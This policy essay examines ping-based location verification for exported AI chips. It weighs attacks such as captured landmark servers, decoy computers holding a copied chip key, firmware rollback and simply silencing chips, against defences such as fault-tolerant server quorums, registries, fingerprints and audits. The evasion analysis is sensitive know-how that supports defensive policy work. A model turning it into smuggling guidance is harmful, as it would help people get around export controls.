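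Brass and Aarne are more convincing than the outline on access to dark fibre. Their concern applies directly to the outline's calibration curve, which doesn't represent private lines. But a system that clears chips only by the fibre limit is much less vulnerable to ordinary dark fibre than either document implies, though hollow-core fibre could still defeat it.

CSET takes a middle position. It warns that the shortcomings of location verification in general limit its "effectiveness and ultimate net value", but still expects it to produce leads for investigators and raise costs for smugglers. Brass and Aarne similarly compare an imperfect system to an email spam filter, which people still use even though sophisticated spam gets through.

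### Captured landmark servers

All of these limits assume that the server reports the time honestly. An adversary who controls a server can have it report any time, including one that is physically impossible for the chip's real location. Falsifying the report is also more convenient than manipulating network traffic, because congestion and routing no longer interfere.

Brass and Aarne cite 2021 work by Jiang and colleagues in which an adversary who manipulated a third of the servers could shift the estimated location by about 700 km, more than the distance from Seoul to Qingdao. A system that clears a chip after one quick reply to one server is even more vulnerable, because an adversary who captured that server could use it to clear any number of smuggled chips.

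An adversary could also interfere with the servers' calibration. O'Gara and colleagues warn that this could make the system's location estimates consistently wrong. For example, if traffic between two servers seemed slower than it was, the system would then treat long delays as short distances. This is another reason not to clear chips based on a calibrated estimate.

The first defence is to make servers hard to capture. Brass and Aarne recommend locked racks and machines that can run only the programs they need. They also warn against placing servers where an adversary could easily get physical access, as state agents could in China. Servers in China would help locate chips there more precisely, but they aren't needed to show that a chip is outside China. The unsigned outline suggests running the measurement inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor meant to keep keys and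 code safe from the machine's owner. The server could then use attestation to prove that nobody has changed its software. Its clock may still be vulnerable, and O'Gara and colleagues list attacks on the clock as a separate risk.

The second defence is to design the system to tolerate some dishonest servers. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) starts from a machine's claimed location and estimates how far from it the machine could really be in each direction. It reports the largest uncertainty in every direction, so that dishonest servers cannot make a false location look certain by hiding the true one. This enlarges the region where the machine could be, and therefore causes more false alarms.

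Suppose at most f of the servers near a chip are dishonest. If f + 1 servers each report a bound that excludes every restricted country, at least one of them is honest, and one honest physical bound is enough to clear the chip. But the dishonest servers could also refuse to clear any chip, so the system needs 2f + 1 servers in range to be sure of clearing an honest chip with a good connection. That means three servers to tolerate one dishonest server, and five to tolerate two. Outside dense regions, a network of a few dozen servers worldwide would often have too few in range.

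Using many servers doesn't help if one weakness affects them all. Alpay and Alpay used a consensus method to discard one faulty probe out of 169, which worked because the other probes did not share its error. An adversary who captured many servers through the same software flaw could make their false reports agree. Using several hosting companies and different software would reduce that risk.

### Route checks, nearby servers and registries

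Route checks compare the path messages take with the distance the timing suggests. A message that supposedly crossed one city should not have passed through another country. Investigators can use traceroute, a tool that lists the routers along a path, or ask internet providers and exchange points for their records.

Gill and colleagues found that location methods using traceroute routes as well as delays did worse against a sophisticated adversary than methods using delays alone, because the routes gave the adversary more information to falsify. A company with its own large network, connected to the internet at three or more widely separated points, could in theory make a machine appear anywhere by inventing routers inside that network. A smaller operator is less able to do this. If all its traffic enters through one router, any selective delay shows up on the last part of the path and varies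 suspiciously depending on which server sent the message.

Independent records from internet providers are harder to fake, unless the provider is helping the smuggler. O'Gara and colleagues warn that such collusion would make timing attacks easier, and consider network data useful but insufficient on its own. Brass and Aarne leave open whether anyone can reliably detect the use of dark fibre. Route checks therefore look better suited to choosing which chips to investigate than to clearing them.

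Nearby servers offer more protection, because a signal can't travel far in a very short round trip, whatever link it uses. Brass and Aarne expect several servers around each site to defeat most attempts to speed up or slow down all replies. They are less confident about selective manipulation, which changes only some replies, and note that each extra server is another possible target. However, selective manipulation mainly threatens estimated positions. If the system instead relies on physical limits and requires several servers to agree, extra servers should improve security on balance.

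With a chip registry, the system can check whether a chip is at its declared location. In the outline's design, the first server a chip contacts passes the chip's address to other servers within range of that location. A smuggler then has to make the chip appear to be there, not merely outside China. Brass and Aarne think this would force smugglers to obtain large numbers of chips registered within several hundred kilometres of the chips' actual location.

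The registry only helps if the system also enforces a maximum delay. Without one, any sufficiently slow reply can pass, as in the Gdansk example. The registry also has to stay accurate when chips change owners. CSET would make a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several resales. Avellar and Grunewald caution that a registry covering re-exports would need cooperation from re-exporters and foreign governments, which may not be available everywhere.

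If the registry works, smugglers have more reason to register chips just across a border from their real destination, where it is hardest to tell from timing which side the chips are on. Regulators could respond by requiring physical inspections for large purchases in those areas, regardless of the ping results.

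## Can something other than the chip answer, or can the chip stay silent?

A quick, correctly signed reply shows that the chip's secret key is near the landmark server. The processor that does the AI work is normally there too, because the key is inside the chip. But someone who copied the key could answer from near the server while the processor ran thousands of kilometres away. A much simpler option for a smuggler is to make sure the chip never replies.

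### Relays and decoys

Suppose a company registers a chip in Singapore but runs it in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away. In a relay attack, an ordinary computer in Singapore would receive each challenge, pass it to the chip in Shanghai and send back the signed reply. The round trip to Shanghai would take at least 38 ms in fibre, and about 25 ms even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A server in Singapore needs a reply within about 20 ms to rule out China, so the relay would fail.

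A decoy is much more dangerous. If the computer in Singapore held a copy of the chip's key, it could sign the challenge itself and reply within a millisecond or two. The system would then clear a chip that was really in Shanghai. The decoy wouldn't need an AI chip, only the key and a cheap computer. Neither extra landmark servers nor a stricter rule for converting time into distance would help, because the system would be correctly measuring the distance to the decoy.

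The host CPU, the ordinary processor that relays messages for most AI chips, could also answer in the chip's place. The unsigned outline therefore requires that the CPU be unable to copy the chip's key, use it remotely or sign replies itself. If the CPU could sign replies, the timing would locate the CPU, and the AI chip could be somewhere else.

Each timed reply also needs its own signature from the AI chip, on a number the server has only just sent. In the outline, the chip proves its identity as it connects, and each landmark server then sends a series of pings. If the chip signed only at the start, it could do so from Shanghai while a CPU in Singapore answered every ping. Newer products that combine the CPU and the AI chip in one unit reduce this risk, because the two can't be far apart.

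The same concern applies to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which uses a small program on the host machine to send data to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia, the service uses attestation to confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. Attestation alone doesn't show which part of the machine answers the timed messages, so an outside assessor would need to check. The service offers attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Hopper chips do support attestation, since Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same procedure for both generations.

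### How well the chip protects its key

Petrie told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the die, the piece of silicon that forms the chip. The key is very small and difficult to remove. AI Frontiers adds that removing it would take highly specialised tools, but this might not deter a motivated actor.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are less confident about the key. It belongs to Confidential Computing, a set of Nvidia security features that mainly protect a customer's data on a machine someone else runs. Citing a 2025 Nvidia white paper, they point out that Nvidia did not design these features to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access. Tee and Happel think a smuggler, who owns the machine and can take as long as necessary, could extract the key with laboratory equipment, though they don't cite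 a case of anyone doing this to an Nvidia AI chip.

Even if extraction is possible, it may be too slow for large-scale smuggling. Each chip has its own key, so a laboratory would have to repeat the work for every chip and risk destroying some of them. AI Frontiers describes a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million (roughly $37,000 each) to Russia. At one key a day, a single laboratory would need almost 22 years to extract 8,000 keys. The smuggler would also need a convincing site for the decoys. The chips alone in a real data centre with 8,000 H100s can draw more than 5 megawatts, so a room of cheap computers would look odd to an inspector and its electricity bill would be too low.

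A firmware flaw that exposed keys would be much worse, because an attacker could use it on every affected chip. Firmware tampering that leaves the key secret helps a smuggler less, because altered firmware can't make a signal travel faster or sign a random number before the server sends it.

Chips that accept only firmware signed by their maker block most alterations, but an owner might still try a rollback, which means reinstalling an older signed version that has a known flaw. The chip could refuse older versions, but it isn't clear how reliably the H100 does this. This matters because H100s already in use would get location verification through a firmware update. The landmark server could also reject any chip whose attestation shows outdated firmware. That works only while the chip's key stays secret, because anyone who has the key can sign a false statement about which version is running.

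A system could also run the host CPU's part of the exchange in a secure enclave, but this is a poor substitute for a signature from the AI chip. Since 2025, security researchers have published successful attacks on the enclaves in mainstream server processors.

### Recognising a chip without its key

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by a hardware fingerprint, a pattern that comes from small manufacturing differences. Their program makes threads across the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. The server sends a random number, called the seed, that changes the set of competing threads and how long each one waits. A different seed gives a different pattern, so an adversary can't keep resending one stored answer.

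Someone has to record each chip's patterns for many seeds before the chip is sold. Weekly checks for five years would use 260 seeds. If the manufacturer ran the program eight times for each seed, as Tee and Happel did for their records, registration would take about 100 minutes of running time per chip. That seems practical for new chips, but chips already in use would have to be registered while their owners controlled them.

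Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s, doing ten runs with each of two seeds on every chip. They used eight of each ten runs as the chip's record and checked whether the other two matched the right chip. A single run matched correctly 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from a pair of runs raised accuracy to 100%, with a 95% confidence lower bound of 98.5%. Because all the chips were the same model, this is good evidence that individual H200s differ measurably. But a 1.2% error rate would mean about 1,200 mismatches each time 100,000 chips were checked, and they expect that larger numbers of chips will require more runs.

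The time each run takes is a more serious problem. A run lasts about 2.9 seconds, which the server has to subtract from the total before it can calculate a distance. Tee and Happel warn that an adversary could hide extra travel time in the normal variation between runs, or gain time by overclocking the chip or improving the program. They don't report how much the running time varies, but a variation of 1% would be 29 ms. At 100 km per ms, that would leave roughly 2,900 km of slack, more than the distance from Singapore to Hainan.

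Distinguishing Seoul from Qingdao would require predicting the running time to within 6 ms, or about 0.2%. If the program took only 30 ms, its running time could vary by 20% and still meet that limit. But such a short run would collect much less information about the chip, and Tee and Happel did not test one.

Timing a quick signed reply and requesting the slow fingerprint separately would not solve the problem either. A decoy in Singapore with a stolen key could send the quick reply and pass the seed to the real chip in Shanghai. The fingerprint would be correct, and the extra 38 ms or more would be hard to notice in a run of 2.9 seconds. The test would show that the real chip was working and connected to a network, but not where it was.

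Alpay and Alpay's method has this problem. Their fingerprint is a map of how long each of the chip's processing units takes to reach different parts of memory. They recognise that a host could forward a challenge to another machine, and write that the fingerprint "closes that gap". It does help to expose a substitute chip. But in their location tests, the probes timed replies from a network port on the host machine, while a separate program measured the chip. The resulting certificate links the two sets of records with a cryptographic hash, which can show that nobody changed the records afterwards, but not that the port and the chip were in the same place. A host near the probes could answer the timed messages while a chip in another country ran the program.

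Their map is also meant to be the same every time, so a host could store and resend it, as Tee and Happel warn about any fixed fingerprint. The evidence on identity is also thin. Alpay and Alpay rented five chips, but the identity test compared only two, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. These are different models with 170 and 188 processing units, so counting the units would tell them apart. The reported 100% accuracy is for 358 sets of measurements, one for each unit on the two chips. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether their method can distinguish chips of the same model, and rely on earlier research for that.

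Their stability result is better. The RTX 5090's map hardly changed during six hours at full load, and every later map had a correlation above 0.999 with the first. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether their own fingerprint stays stable after transport, restarts and temperature changes.

For now, fingerprints look more useful to inspectors than to landmark servers. An inspector can disconnect a machine from every network, so that a distant chip cannot supply the fingerprint during the three-second wait. The check would also expose replica servers and copied keys, if someone had registered the real chip's fingerprint beforehand.

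### Chips that don't answer

An owner can easily silence a chip by unplugging its network cable, even though copying its key is difficult. A critique in Tech Policy Press argues that owners can route location pings through proxies or disable them "with relative ease". It is right about disabling pings, but its argument about proxies fails if the system enforces a strict maximum delay. Alpay and Alpay also concede that a host can cut the power or refuse to run their test.

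A silent chip may be in a data centre in China, but it may also be broken, in a warehouse, or behind a firewall that nobody has configured. Its silence isn't evidence of where it is, so officials know only that the owner hasn't shown it to be in a permitted place.

Silence from many chips is more informative than silence from one. In the fleet of 1,056 chips mentioned earlier, operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 chips a year, and a buyer with 2,000 would lose about nine. If several hundred of that buyer's chips went silent, faults would be a poor explanation.

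If smugglers divert a chip before anyone installs it, it may never send a first reply. Nobody would notice the missing reply without a record of the sale and a date by which the chip should be running. CNAS suggests that BIS could use its existing powers to require notification of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. The unsigned outline would also have owners report when they resell a chip or take it out of service. These reports could be false, so BIS would sometimes have to ask to see a chip that an owner claims to have scrapped.

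Air-gapped data centres would rely on audits instead of pings. If the audits were annual and predictable, an owner could move chips soon after one and have most of a year before anyone noticed.

If a connected chip went silent, the owner would normally have to explain why and restore the connection, and inspectors would follow up if that failed. The outline also includes a harsher option, in which chips slow down or switch off after failed checks. Unplugging the cable would then be pointless, but any false alarm could disrupt an honest customer's work. Under the outline, chips would use this option only after tests had shown the system to be accurate and secure, and future chips might need stronger protection against tampering. According to AI Frontiers, a secure version could also require more extensive changes to the chips.

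On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). This partly answers the objection that smugglers would never sign up. But Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse (Voltgrid News, 2026, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*).

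A rule for neoclouds also does little about chips that pass through several sellers. McGuire writes that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Nvidia's chief executive told senators that he was not accountable for which companies his customers sold to.

CSET wants one body to be responsible for each chip's location, partly to prevent this. If each seller tracked only its own buyer, one dishonest reseller could hide where a chip went. The responsible body would also have to report chips that were in the wrong place. It could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Chip designers seem the weakest choice, because they would be reporting on their own customers.

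### What an imperfect check is worth

CSET judges that location verification would improve enforcement despite its serious shortcomings. Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare pings with physical inspections. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. This strongly favours pings, but the result depends on the model's assumptions and doesn't show how much smuggling either method would prevent. Feldgoise says the added costs could deter some smuggling, but he calls the amount "unknowable".

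Supporters of a mandate reply that a check can be useful without being secure against everyone. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that location verification would make evasion harder, more expensive and more likely to be detected. Its comparison with tracking pizzas and Ubers is weak, since couriers and drivers rarely have a reason to hide, but the main argument is reasonable. AI Frontiers similarly argues that early signs of suspicious activity would let BIS investigate faster and raise the risk of getting caught.

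How much a smuggler's costs rise depends on what happens to silent chips. A smuggler who wants chips to keep passing the test may have to extract thousands of keys, which is expensive. Disconnecting the chips costs almost nothing unless somebody investigates, and AI Frontiers describes BIS as badly underfunded. Feldgoise considers it impossible to prevent smuggling completely and describes the aim as detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings, so investigators could start with the buyers who have the most silent chips.
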